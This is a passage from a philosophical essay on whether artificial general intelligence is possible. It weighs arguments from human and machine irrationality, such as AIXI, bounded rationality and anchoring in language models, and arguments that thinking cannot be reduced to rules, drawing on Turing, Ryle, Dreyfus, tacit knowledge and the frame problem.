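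These results concern the hardest cases, and the conclusion that such problems are intractable assumes that P and NP differ. Another requirement of ideal rationality is impossible to meet whether or not they differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, standard probability theory requires people to know everything that follows logically from what they already accept. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that someone betting on a remote digit of π would therefore have to calculate it, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. He thought that "some departures from theory are inevitable, and some even laudable". Full compliance is impossible for anyone who accepts the basic laws of arithmetic, however much they calculate, because logicians proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every arithmetical statement, whether it follows from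 those laws.

The rules of probability also leave open which probabilities a reasoner should start with. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter filled that gap in 2000 with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the world produces its observations, and favours short programs. It then follows the plan π with the highest value of

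Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, π)

Here q ranges over the programs that reproduce everything the agent has observed so far, ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and R(q, π) is the total reward that the plan π would earn if q were the true description of the world. Suppose the agent has seen 0101010101. A program that repeats "01" forever fits, and so does one that switches to all 1s after the tenth digit. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it gets about one millionth of the first program's weight.

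No computer can run AIXI. To work out the sum, the agent would have to know which programs reproduce its observations, but some programs run for ever without producing the next digit, and no algorithm can identify all of them. Hutter also defined a computable version that considers only programs up to a length l and stops each one after t steps, but the time it needs for each decision grows like t × 2ˡ. AIXI's success also depends on the programming language used to measure length, so an agent can be ideally rational by this definition and still do badly. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that with a badly chosen language, AIXI can stick to one policy indefinitely because it gives too much weight to the hypothesis that any change would be disastrous.

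A2, the premise that no machine can be ideally rational, is therefore true, but for reasons that apply equally to people. If A1 were also true, no person could have general intelligence, so argument A proves too much. Someone like Penrose, who thinks that brains escape the limits on computation, could deny that the theorems apply to people, but the experiments would still show that people aren't ideally rational.

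The engineer Tshilidzi Marwala reached a similar view of machines. According to The Next Web's *Moving beyond 'all models are wrong' and into rational AI* (2018), he argues that machines can never be fully rational but can be more rational than humans. One of his reasons is that AI systems rely on simplified models of the world, and a decision based on a false model can't be rational. This reason is mistaken, because having a false picture of the world doesn't break any rule of logic or probability. His better reason is that a machine usually can't establish that it has found the best possible option.

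### How rational an agent has to be

A1 is false, but a weaker version of it might be true. In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) argued that to have beliefs and desires at all, a creature must draw some, but not necessarily all, of the conclusions its beliefs support, and take some of the actions they make appropriate. A woman who wants to stay dry and believes it is raining may sometimes forget her umbrella. But if nothing she ever did fitted that belief and desire, nobody would have grounds for saying she had them.

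Some philosophers reject even this minimum and hold that believers can be irrational without limit. But general intelligence must require some minimum of rationality, since nobody could run a hospital or prove theorems without drawing many correct conclusions. So a more defensible version of A1 is that general intelligence requires reasoning good enough for the tasks people do. To keep argument A valid, A2 would then have to be that no machine can reason that well. The results about consistency, belief networks and AIXI don't support that claim, because people are subject to the same limits and still reason well enough.

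Defenders of the ideal often reply that people should come as close to it as they can. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, on this view a reflective adult who checks many of her beliefs is more rational than a young child who checks few. This may be a good account of what makes one reasoner better than another, but it treats rationality as a matter of degree and gives no reason to think that general intelligence requires perfect rationality.

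### Reasoning well with limited resources

Bounded rationality is reasoning that does well given limited time, memory and information. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, proposed in 1955 that economists judge decisions by what a creature with limited information and computing power could achieve. He suggested that people often *satisfice*, which means they set a standard, look at options one at a time and take the first that meets it.

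Suppose flats are equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100, and a buyer subtracts 2 points for the time each viewing takes. Someone who views 50 flats and takes the best can expect a score of about 98, but must subtract 100 points for the viewings. Someone who takes the first flat that scores at least 80 can expect a score of 90 and needs five viewings on average, so her expected net score is 80. She doesn't have to choose her standard precisely, since any standard from 60 to 90 gives an expected net score of at least 75.

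Satisficing describes a method but doesn't say how good a method has to be. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard that they called bounded optimality. A program p is bounded-optimal for a machine M and a set of environments E if

V(p, M, E) ≥ V(p′, M, E) for every program p′ that M can run,

where V is the expected utility of running the program on that machine in those environments. Suppose a sorting machine has two seconds to read the address on each letter. A program that needs three seconds and never makes a mistake sorts no letters in time, so a program that takes one second and reads 90% of addresses correctly is better. If the machine had four seconds, the slower program would be better.

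A machine with finite memory can run only finitely many different programs, so one of them must be at least as good as all the others. Bounded optimality is therefore always possible, unlike ideal rationality. But finding the best program may be extremely hard, and nothing guarantees that evolution found it for the human brain.

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar standard to human thought. On their *resource-rational* account, many biases result from making good use of limited time and mental effort. In their best-known example, anchoring, they suggest that people start from some number and adjust it step by step, stopping when another step would not be worth the extra time and effort.

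Suppose someone has to estimate how many days Mars takes to orbit the Sun. She starts from Earth's figure, 365, and with unlimited thought she would use everything she knows about planets to arrive at 685. Each adjustment halves the gap between her current estimate and 685. The table assigns a penalty of 1 for each day of error and 30 for each adjustment.

| Adjustments | Answer | Cost of error | Cost of thinking | Total |
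|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 365 | 320 | 0 | 320 |
| 1 | 525 | 160 | 30 | 190 |
| 2 | 605 | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| 3 | 645 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| 4 | 665 | 20 | 120 | 140 |

She does best to stop after three adjustments and answer 645 days, which is 40 days too close to her starting point. If she is in a hurry and the penalty for each adjustment is 60, she should stop after two. If the penalty for errors doubles, she should make four. Her answer is biased in every case, even though she uses her time as well as she can.

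The account therefore predicts that people will adjust further when accuracy matters more. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich found that paying people for accuracy made them adjust further from a starting number they had thought of themselves, but not from one the experimenter had supplied. This is a difficulty for Lieder and Griffiths, because in the classic anchoring experiments the experimenter supplies the number, and participants often know it is irrelevant. Adjusting too little may be a sensible way to save effort, but that does not explain why people start from an irrelevant number.

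Anchoring also seems to grow when people have less memory to spare. In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) asked 289 people for estimates such as the length of the Mississippi, and gave them a misleading number either before or after some background information. Estimates were closer to the misleading number when it came first: on average, their distance from it was 51% of the true value's distance from it, compared with 68% when it came after the information. In a second experiment, with 175 people, this difference was larger when people had to remember six digits instead of two. It was also larger among people with less working memory, at 0.61 standard deviations for the lowest third and 0.24 for the highest.

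Wu and colleagues' claim that these results confirm precise predictions is doubtful. They predicted that the order of presentation would make a difference of 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations, and they report 0.52. But the averages and spreads they give for the first experiment imply a difference of nearly 0.8. The direction of the effect fits the resource-rational account, but the experiments don't show that people's bias is the right size for their resources.

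A theorist who decides how much time and effort reasoning takes after seeing people's answers can make almost any mistake look optimal, so bounded rationality is testable only if researchers measure the time and effort separately. Some errors also don't seem to save effort. For example, the students who preferred the faulty argument about Linda had the correct one in front of them. Bounded rationality therefore probably explains only some human errors. But it does give a reason to expect that even a well-designed machine would sometimes break the rules of ideal rationality, because following them would take too long.

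### Machines that make mistakes

Large language models break these rules. Wu and colleagues tested 12 models for anchoring and reported rates for six of them, ranging from 38% to 51%. The models belong to the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. But Wu and colleagues also argue mathematically that some bias is unavoidable in any model of this type.

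The argument starts from the way these models read. They process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and while processing each token they can draw only on that token and those before it. The first token can therefore influence the processing of every later one, while the last can influence nothing but the output. If a model spreads its attention evenly over everything it has read so far, the total attention that the token in position j of n receives is proportional to

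1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/n

In a text of four tokens, this comes to about 2.08 for the first token and 0.25 for the last.

This explains why early information might have an advantage, but it doesn't prove that bias is inevitable. The theorem about order assumes that a model's output depends on the position of its tokens as well as their content. Its conclusion, that changing the order sometimes changes the output, is nearly the same as that assumption. The theorem doesn't show that the earliest items always have an advantage.

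Another of the theorems concerns how much computation it takes to remove the bias. Averaging a model's answers over every possible order of n items takes n! runs, which is over 3.6 million for ten items. But by the paper's formula, 2,500 randomly chosen orders would be enough to reduce the expected error to 0.01. If the order of a list really doesn't matter, a program could also sort the items alphabetically before passing them to the model. The model might then favour items near the start of the alphabet, but it would give the same answer whatever order the items came in.

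Newer models still make mistakes on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

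If mistakes were spread evenly and at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The models did better because their mistakes were concentrated in a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every run, and about half from questions it sometimes got right.

People and models also had difficulty with different tasks. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had most trouble with tasks that people found easy, such as counting objects and reading text in pictures, and errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. The overall scores of people and models are not comparable, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly. But the pattern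 still poses a problem for A1, because it shows that a machine can be closer than people are to the logical ideal and still be worse at everyday tasks.

Nobody has given people a comparable test of consistency, but *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a small experiment in which 70 people answered reasoning questions and were later asked again the ones they had got wrong. One question was where Chicago is in relation to Ali, who was facing the city and then turned right. The second answers were moderately consistent with the first, which suggests that people, too, make some mistakes reliably and others by chance. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) found that, across nine tests for AI, people chose the official answer only 69.7% of the time on average, although some of the official answers may be wrong. A rule that disqualified any machine without a perfect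 score would also disqualify people.

Inconsistency can still stop a machine from doing a person's job. If a task has 100 steps and a worker gets each step right 99% of the time, the chance of completing it without a mistake is 37%. People manage such tasks because they notice mistakes and correct them, often with help.

### People who correct one another

Cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. On their view, people are lazy and one-sided when they produce arguments but much more careful when they judge someone else's. In an experiment by Mercier and colleagues, participants gave reasons for their answers to logic problems and later assessed reasons presented as someone else's. Some of these were actually their own, and more than half of the participants who didn't notice rejected them.

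Groups can therefore do much better than their members. When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students Wason's card task in 1998, 9% of those working alone chose the correct cards, compared with 75% of groups that discussed it. Discussion helps because one person who sees the answer can explain it to the others. If the groups had only voted, the right answer would usually have lost.

One objection to the optimists' argument is that the general intelligence needed to build hospitals and prove theorems may belong to communities with writing, schools and scientific journals, not to the individuals who fail psychologists' tests. If so, the optimists' conclusion doesn't follow, because their argument combines the intelligence of communities with the irrationality of individuals.

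The objection has some force, but it isn't enough to defend A1, because communities aren't ideally rational either. Suppose one person could use a truth table to check the consistency of beliefs involving n basic claims. Each additional claim doubles the table, so eight billion people (about 2³³) sharing the work equally could check only about n + 33 claims in the same time. Individuals also do a great deal without institutions. A child learns to speak, find her way around and predict what other people will do, and although she learns from others, nobody has to check her reasoning at every step.

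The objection affects what would count as a fair comparison. If people need notes, instruments and critical colleagues to prove a theorem, a machine should have them too. Mercier and Sperber's account doesn't imply that only humans can benefit from criticism. But adding more machines helps only if they make different mistakes. Three reasoners who are each right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will reach the right answer by majority vote about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, voting doesn't help. Kelly and colleagues found that different models often failed on the same question. Fifteen of the 18 models got one spatial puzzle wrong at least once, although they had little trouble with its three close variants. Asking one model the same question several times should remove many of its chance errors, but not the mistakes it makes every time.

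### Whether creativity depends on irrationality

Some critics think people's errors in reasoning are part of what makes them intelligent. Roitblat's essay for the MIT Press Reader, *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, calls people's departures from logical thought "essential features that enable human intelligence". If he is right, machines that lack these features would be at a disadvantage for being more logical than people.

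Roitblat's main examples are insight problems, which become easy once someone sees them in a new way. In one, a drawer contains black and brown socks in a ratio of five to four, and the question is how many you must take out to be sure of a matching pair. Many people try to use the ratio, but the answer is three, because there are only two colours. Roitblat argues that people working on such problems often can't tell whether they are getting closer to the answer, whereas most machine learning depends on measuring progress.

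That may make insight problems hard for some machines, but it doesn't connect insight with irrationality. No rule of logic or probability forbids looking at a problem in a new way, and the solution to the sock problem is a short logical proof. The rules of rationality do not determine which description of a problem to try, which is a reason to think that rationality isn't sufficient for intelligence. This leaves open whether breaking the rules ever helps.

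Roitblat has a better case on hasty generalisation. People often draw a general conclusion from one or two examples. This can produce prejudice, but it may also let them learn from far fewer examples than most machine-learning systems need. Any learner that generalises from a few examples must rely on assumptions that go beyond them, and it will go wrong when those assumptions are false. But it need not break any rule of rational reasoning. Under Bayes' rule, someone who starts with strong expectations can reach a confident conclusion from little evidence, as people do when they taste one bad oyster and leave the rest.

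He also observes that the same mental processes produce both correct and incorrect decisions. This suggests that many errors are side effects of methods that usually work, as the resource-rational account also implies. If so, the errors themselves would contribute nothing. In the outbreak problem, for example, noticing that a treatment saves lives is useful, but changing one's choice because someone has reworded the options achieves nothing.

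Where irregular behaviour does help, programmers can build it in. Simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, sometimes accepts a change that makes a solution worse, because a program that accepts only improvements can get stuck where every small change is worse. An engineer might use it to arrange the components on a chip.

Roitblat predicts only that computers will lag behind people "for some time" on problems that need creativity or common sense, not that they can never catch up. In mathematics, at least, this prediction is already out of date. Kelly and colleagues list recent AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Someone could reply that the models behind such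 work are irregular too, since they anchor on irrelevant numbers and give different answers on different days, but that would mean machines also have the quirks that are supposed to make people creative.

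## Whether thinking can be reduced to step-by-step procedures

Argument B contrasts human thought, which supposedly does not consist in following rules (B1), with computers, which only follow rules (B2). It does not depend on people making mistakes, and much of what people do well seems to support B1. For example, someone who tells a good joke or cycles through heavy traffic usually can't give any rules for doing it.

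### Two meanings of "rule"

Turing (1950) discussed an early version of this argument, which he called the argument from informality of behaviour. He agreed that nobody can write a set of rules that covers every situation a person might meet. For example, a driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a faulty signal might show both. She may decide that stopping is safer, but that decision may lead to another difficulty that no rule covers.

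People may be machines even if they don't live by a complete set of rules. Critics who concluded otherwise reasoned, in Turing's reconstruction, that a man who regulated his life by such a set would be no better than a machine, but no such set exists, so men are not machines. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise doesn't rule out machines that work without such rules. The same reasoning would show that a poodle is not a dog, because all spaniels are dogs and a poodle is not a spaniel.

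Turing suspected that people overlook the gap because they confuse "rules of conduct" with "laws of behaviour". A rule of conduct is a precept that someone can know and act on, such as stopping at red lights. A law of behaviour is a law of nature that applies to a person's body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". The critics' argument becomes much stronger if it refers to laws of behaviour instead, because Turing accepted that anything regulated by such laws is a machine of some sort, and that any such machine is regulated by such laws. But critics then have to show that no complete laws of behaviour exist, and the lack of a rulebook is no evidence for that. Scientists look for such laws by observation, and Turing knew of no circumstances in which they could say they had searched enough to rule them out.

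He supported this with a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. Given any sixteen-digit number, it returned another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the next one. Testing one number every two seconds for a thousand years would cover fewer than two in a million of the possible numbers. An observer could therefore fail to find any pattern in a machine's behaviour even though a short program produced all of it.

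Argument B has the same ambiguity. If a rule is a precept that the thinker knows and consults, B1 is plausible but B2 is not, because a computer doesn't consult a precept when it adds two numbers. If a rule is any exact step in how a machine works, B2 is true, but nobody has shown that brains work without such steps. The main reply to argument B is therefore that a skill nobody can state as rules may still be the product of exact steps at a lower level.

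The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known critic of early AI, accepted in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that Turing had answered the original argument, but he asked why anyone should presume that the right kind of laws exist. The movements of a human body presumably obey physics, and a computer could in principle solve the equations. In Dreyfus's view, that would not show that people think by processing information according to rules. If solvable equations were enough to make something a Turing machine, he pointed out, planes and boats would be Turing machines too. A computer that solves the equations for a chemical device is processing data about the chemicals, not whatever information the device itself processes.

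This is a good objection to the claim that the brain is a computer, but argument B also has to rule out a computer that matches human thought by working differently. Dreyfus granted that someone could in principle build an artificial agent with a body from "components sufficiently like those which make up a human being". He meant only to deny that a digital computer would be enough. Such an agent would still be a machine, so he had conceded that AGI is possible in principle.

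### Rules for applying rules

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that acting intelligently always means first considering a rule and then carrying it out. On this view, a chef has to recite the recipe to himself before he can cook. Ryle objected that people can consider rules intelligently or stupidly. A man who sees someone drowning knows thousands of rules, and he would be foolish to think of a recipe or a rule of logic. If every intelligent act required him to consider a rule first, then choosing the right rule would require considering another, and so would choosing that one, so he would never begin the rescue.

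Ryle remarked that a soldier doesn't become a shrewd general merely by endorsing the principles of Clausewitz. Even with the right maxim in mind, he would still have to apply it to a particular river, and another maxim about how to apply maxims would raise the same problem.

The regress is a convincing objection to the legend. It shows that people must often act intelligently without considering rules, but not that they do so without any mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* explains that in this context Ryle used "knowledge-that" to mean considering recipes or other instructions to guide one's actions. A computer doesn't consider its instructions in that sense. The instruction to add two numbers is a pattern of voltages that switches some parts of the processor on and others off, and the circuit produces the sum without needing a further instruction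 about how to obey the first.

*The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (Fodor, 1968) uses a fable to show how such a regress could end. A little man in a person's head keeps a library of instructions. When the person wants to tie his shoes, the little man takes down the right book, reads that he should take the left end of the lace in the left hand, and presses a button marked with those words. This sets off cogs, levers and hydraulics that move the hand. If the button seems to leave too much unexplained, Fodor suggests, the little man could telephone a foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, whose workers have simpler jobs, such as looking for traces of shoelace or bending a finger. The explanation ends once every job is simple enough for a mechanism to do. Stich and Nichols recount that Daniel Dennett and other philosophers later developed this strategy.

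Fodor admitted that he knew of no correct theory of the mechanisms involved and that the little man only stood in for them. The fable therefore shows that a regress of instructions can stop, but not that it stops this way in people.

Ryle had another reason for calling people, but not simple machines, intelligent. A skilled person is ready to notice lapses and correct them, whereas a well-regulated clock keeps good time without trying to. This reason doesn't exclude a machine that can notice and correct its own lapses. Turing expected that a computer would soon be able to observe the results of its own behaviour and modify its programs to achieve some purpose better.

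### Knowledge that nobody can state

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, summed up tacit knowledge in the remark that we can know more than we can tell. Peter Denning's case against AGI in *Turing's Mistake* is based on it. *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, his publisher's announcement of the book, lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that he thinks machines cannot learn:

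- common sense
- everyday dealings with other people and the environment
- feelings and perceptions
- performance skills
- social and historical culture

Denning argues that a computer can process only what has a physical code and that tacit knowledge resists encoding, which he calls the representation problem. A virtuoso violinist, for example, can't tell a pupil how she produces a beautiful sound. He also cites Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to compile a database of common sense, which had 25 million entries after 40 years and still did not make computer programs into experts. An earlier column in Communications of the ACM, whose remarks on Cyc recur almost word for word in the book, argues that language models are unlikely to discover tacit knowledge because they learn from recorded text and people can't write that knowledge down.

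Judging whether a phrase is grammatical is a good test of this argument because speakers' knowledge of their language is largely tacit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of Ruth, who can tell someone that Chicago is the largest city in Illinois but can't state the theory of meaning she knows as an English speaker. Similarly, English speakers notice that "a big old box" sounds right and "an old big box" sounds odd, but few can say why.

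A very simple program can learn to make this judgement. It stores one number for each of four adjectives, starting at 0, and accepts a pair of adjectives only if the first has the higher number. It then reads three phrases over and over: "big old box", "old red box" and "red wooden box". Whenever it rejects a phrase, it adds 1 to the first adjective's number and subtracts 1 from the second's.

| After reading the phrases | big | old | red | wooden |
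|---|---|---|---|---|
| not at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| once | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| twice | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| three times | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

From then on the program accepts all three phrases, so the numbers stop changing. It also accepts "big wooden box" and rejects "wooden big box", although it was trained on neither. Nobody gave it a rule about English, and nothing in it refers to size, age, colour or material. Yet it is an algorithm that anyone could carry out with pencil and paper.

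The program could learn the order because people's knowledge of it had affected what they wrote, even though none of them had stated it. This is the weakness in the column's argument about recorded text. The example shows that a machine can encode a skill even when people fail to put it into words. It doesn't show that brains work this way, or that every kind of tacit knowledge leaves such clear traces. Kurt Fenstermacher distinguished between articulating knowledge and encoding it in 2005, in an abstract that Meta-Guide's *Can artificial intelligence generate tacit knowledge?* reproduces. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, writing in Communications of the ACM in 2021, observed that most of AI's recent advances had come in tacit skills, such as recognising faces, for which nobody has a conscious theory.

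Denning himself accepts part of this, writing that neural networks will form tacit knowledge of their own: "Machines cannot read our tacit knowledge and we cannot read theirs." But a network's knowledge is in its weights, which are numbers in a computer's memory. So if a network can have tacit knowledge, a computer can encode knowledge that nobody can put into words.

That leaves Denning with the narrower claim that *human* tacit knowledge can't get into a machine. Microphones can record a violinist's sound, and cameras can record the movement of her bow. Far fewer recordings exist of what she feels through her fingers, so a machine might have too little to learn from, but a lack of data doesn't show that the knowledge can't be encoded. Denning adds that a robot could not grasp how the violinist feels when she plays beautifully. He may be right, but AGI requires only that the robot be able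 to play, whatever it experiences. John Searle's claim that a program could use language without understanding it also concerns the machine's experience rather than its abilities.

### Odd sentences and expert skill

Dreyfus accepted that the linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers had captured much of grammar in formal rules. But those rules describe *competence*, the ability to recognize well-formed sentences. He thought no formal theory could cover *performance*, the use of particular sentences on particular occasions.

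Dreyfus's example was "The idea is in the pen", said in a conversation about promising authors. Listeners find the sentence odd but understand it. A machine with rules about which objects fit into pigpens, playpens and fountain pens could not interpret it, because an idea is not a physical object. Dreyfus argued that a program can only apply a rule or make a blind guess, whereas a speaker can make sense of a usage that no rule covers. Programmers could add rules for breaking the rules, but speakers could break those too and still be understood from context.

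The adjective program is a small counterexample to Dreyfus's claim that a program must apply a rule or guess. It has no rule for "big wooden box", but it bases its answer on what it has learned from other phrases rather than guessing. Language models do this on a far larger scale, and today's models can easily explain what "The idea is in the pen" means in a conversation about authors. Their arithmetic follows exact rules, but they contain no list of permitted uses of "in".

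Dreyfus considered a machine that makes mistakes and revises its rules after someone corrects it. He thought it would always trail people and so could not have human intelligence. But people also misunderstand new expressions until somebody explains them. A machine would be at a disadvantage only if it needed many more corrections than people do.

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, later described five levels of skill. In the brothers' account, according to Communications of the ACM, beginners follow explicit rules, while experts know typical situations so well that they act without rules. The brothers concluded that machines can't reach expert level, because experts don't rely on rules and machines have no biological bodies. Their account of experts may well be right, but their argument about rules works only if a computer has to follow the kind of explicit rules that beginners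 use. A learner driver might memorise the speed at which to change gear, but a neural network trained on thousands of hours of driving need not contain any such rule.

### Finding what is relevant

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, a difficulty for programs that reason about actions by logical proof. If a robot paints a box red, the box's colour changes, but its weight and position stay the same, as do facts unrelated to the box. The program can't simply assume this. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, it might need nearly 100,000 statements that a particular action leaves a particular fact unchanged. Logicians have since found compact ways to state that facts stay the same unless an action changes them.

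Fodor thought the real problem was harder. Almost anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant to what she should believe next, and she can't check everything. In a 1987 essay he invented the word "fridgeon" for any particle that exists while his fridge is on. Whenever he switches on the fridge, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon. A sensible reasoner ignores such changes, but a program can't follow the instruction "ignore what is irrelevant" unless it can already identify what is irrelevant.

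People often can't tell what is relevant either. Most of Wason's participants overlooked the 7 card, and nearly half of the doctors and students at Harvard seem to have ignored how rare the disease was, though both groups had the relevant fact in front of them. If general intelligence required never missing anything relevant, people wouldn't have it. People use a fallible method that usually works, and Fodor's argument doesn't show that a program couldn't use one too.

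Within limits, a computer can check everything. A typical language model compares each word in a text with every earlier word. For a text of 100,000 words, that takes about five billion comparisons, which modern chips can easily handle. The model can't check every *combination* of words, because the number of combinations doubles with each extra word.

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) argues that no algorithm could fully capture how living things find what is relevant. An algorithm operates in what the paper calls a "small world", where someone has fixed the possible objects and moves in advance. Organisms live in a "large world", where the features that might matter form no definite list and share no property that identifies them. To search for the relevant features, an algorithm would first need to determine which features to search through, which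 is another search problem, and so on without end. Since organisms do find what is relevant, the paper concludes that they don't use an algorithm to do it.

This is much like Ryle's regress and has a similar answer. It would also stop organisms from acting if they had to search before every search. Jaeger and colleagues hold that even the simplest bacteria can tell what is relevant. The gut bacterium *E. coli* finds food by swimming straight for longer when the concentration of certain chemicals is rising than when it is falling. Evolution gave it receptors for those chemicals, so it doesn't choose which ones to respond to. A program of a few lines can steer a simulated bacterium in the same way, and a designer or a training process can determine in advance what a machine responds to.

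Jaeger and colleagues also separate the bacterium from the program on the grounds that the bacterium has to keep itself alive, so things can be good or bad for it, while a program's goals come from outside. In their account, an organism's goals, its actions and the opportunities it perceives continually reshape one another, and they argue that no algorithm can fully capture this circular process. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) makes a similar argument and concludes that there will be no AGI until artificial systems exist in a large world.

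Circularity alone doesn't prevent computation, since programs routinely calculate quantities that depend on one another by repeatedly correcting a guess. Whether a machine has goals of its own may matter morally, but whether it is an AGI depends on which tasks it can do. Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can mimic the process, though only superficially and in part. To support argument B, they would have to show that some human task requires what the imitation leaves out. They compare their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, but the analogy doesn't show this.

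One can accept their theory of relevance without accepting their conclusion about computers. They say an earlier version, in which an agent divides its resources among competing goals, stayed within a computational framework. *Realize What Matters* (2026) uses the theory to derive computational principles for organising large amounts of information.

### Hand-written rules and learned systems

Dreyfus wrote mainly about programs that worked from rules and facts supplied by their programmers. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon stated the assumption behind this kind of AI, which is that a *physical symbol system* can have general intelligence and that anything with general intelligence must be one. A physical symbol system is a machine that stores symbols, combines them into larger expressions and transforms those expressions by definite processes.

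For example, a programmer might want a computer to work out how a farmer can get a fox, a goose and a sack of grain across a river. She writes symbols for the animals, the grain, the boat and the two banks, and lists the crossings the puzzle allows. The program then searches for a sequence of crossings that gets everything to the other side. If she hasn't mentioned that boats can leak, the program can't take leaks into account.

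Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe a rival programme, which also began in the early 1950s and tried to simulate the interactions of neurons. Today's neural networks belong to that tradition. The programmer writes a procedure for adjusting the network's weights, and training determines how the network answers a question about boats. A laptop running a neural network is still a physical symbol system in one sense, because it changes digits by exact rules, but those digits don't stand for things like boats or foxes. If symbols have to stand for things in the world, the success of neural networks is some evidence against Newell and Simon's claim that intelligence requires a physical symbol system, although networks may develop something like symbols as they learn.

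Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he warned that early successes had created too much confidence that programs could reproduce any kind of thinking. Collections of rules and facts never produced human common sense, and Cyc is the clearest example. In the introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he treated the debate as "a bygone period of history" and thought the dream of AI was ending. That fairly described programming with rules and facts, but AI research continued with systems that learn.

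Dreyfus's predictions about what computers could never do have fared worse. Lowney (2026) reports in *The Rise of the Machine* that Dreyfus thought computers would never drive cars, because driving depends on skills that nobody can set out as explicit instructions. Yet Waymo now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Dreyfus was probably right that nobody could write out the whole skill, but he was wrong to assume that a computer needs it written out in order to drive.

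Driverless cars still have trouble with roadworks and emergency scenes. These difficulties fit the sociologist Harry Collins's narrower claim, noted by Lowney, that only *collective* tacit knowledge, the know-how that belongs to a society, could not be reduced. Understanding why the police are blocking a road is an example. But the failings of current cars don't show that no machine could learn such know-how.

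Dreyfus's claim that intelligence needs a body is harder to assess. Chatbots hold conversations without one, but they learned from text written by people with bodies. Even if some human tasks require a body, engineers can build a machine with one, so the claim doesn't rule out AGI in principle.

### What would defeat the reply

The reply from levels would fail if the lower level were uncomputable, meaning that some process in neurons had results that no algorithm could calculate or approximate closely enough. If a human skill depended on those results, and no other method could do the same task, no computer could have that skill.

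The fact that brains work with continuous quantities doesn't prove that thinking can't be reduced to step-by-step procedures. Turing accepted this fact, and that a tiny difference in a nerve impulse could have large effects. He compared the brain to a differential analyser, a machine that calculates with continuous quantities and gives slightly inexact answers. A digital computer couldn't predict the exact answer this machine would give if asked for the value of π. But the computer could choose at random among values from 3.12 to 3.16, picking 3.14 just over half the time, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Similarly, an artificial mathematician would only have to be as good at mathematics as a human one, without having to predict what a particular human mathematician will write tomorrow.

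Dreyfus suggested that the amount of computation might also be an obstacle. He cited the physicist Hans Bremermann, who had calculated that no system can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second for each gram of its mass. At that rate, a computer as heavy as the Earth could process about 4 × 10⁹¹ bits in a billion years. A search that doubles with every step would use that up in about 300 steps, so Bremermann's limit rules out some exhaustive searches. But the work needed to simulate a network of neurons only roughly doubles when the number of neurons doubles, if each neuron has the same number of connections.

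Observing people's behaviour could not prove that the lower level is uncomputable. Everything people have ever said and done would fit in a finite record, which a large enough lookup table could reproduce. Even if someone correctly said whether each of a million difficult programs would ever stop, an algorithm could give the same million answers.

Critics would therefore need a theory as well as observations. The theory could be a mathematical argument, such as the one Penrose bases on Gödel's theorem, or a physical account of something in the brain that no algorithm can approximate. Biologists have found no such thing in the brain, though that doesn't prove it doesn't exist.

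## How a neural network can be rewritten as a logic circuit

The main reply to argument B is that exact steps at a lower level can produce a skill nobody can state as rules. For example, anyone who has a neural network's weights can, in principle, rewrite the network as a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with exactly the same outputs. A circuit of fewer than twenty gates is also enough to show that parts that obey logic can produce irrational reasoning. Human irrationality therefore doesn't prove that the brain can't consist of such parts, though people sometimes infer that it does.

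### Gates made from neurons

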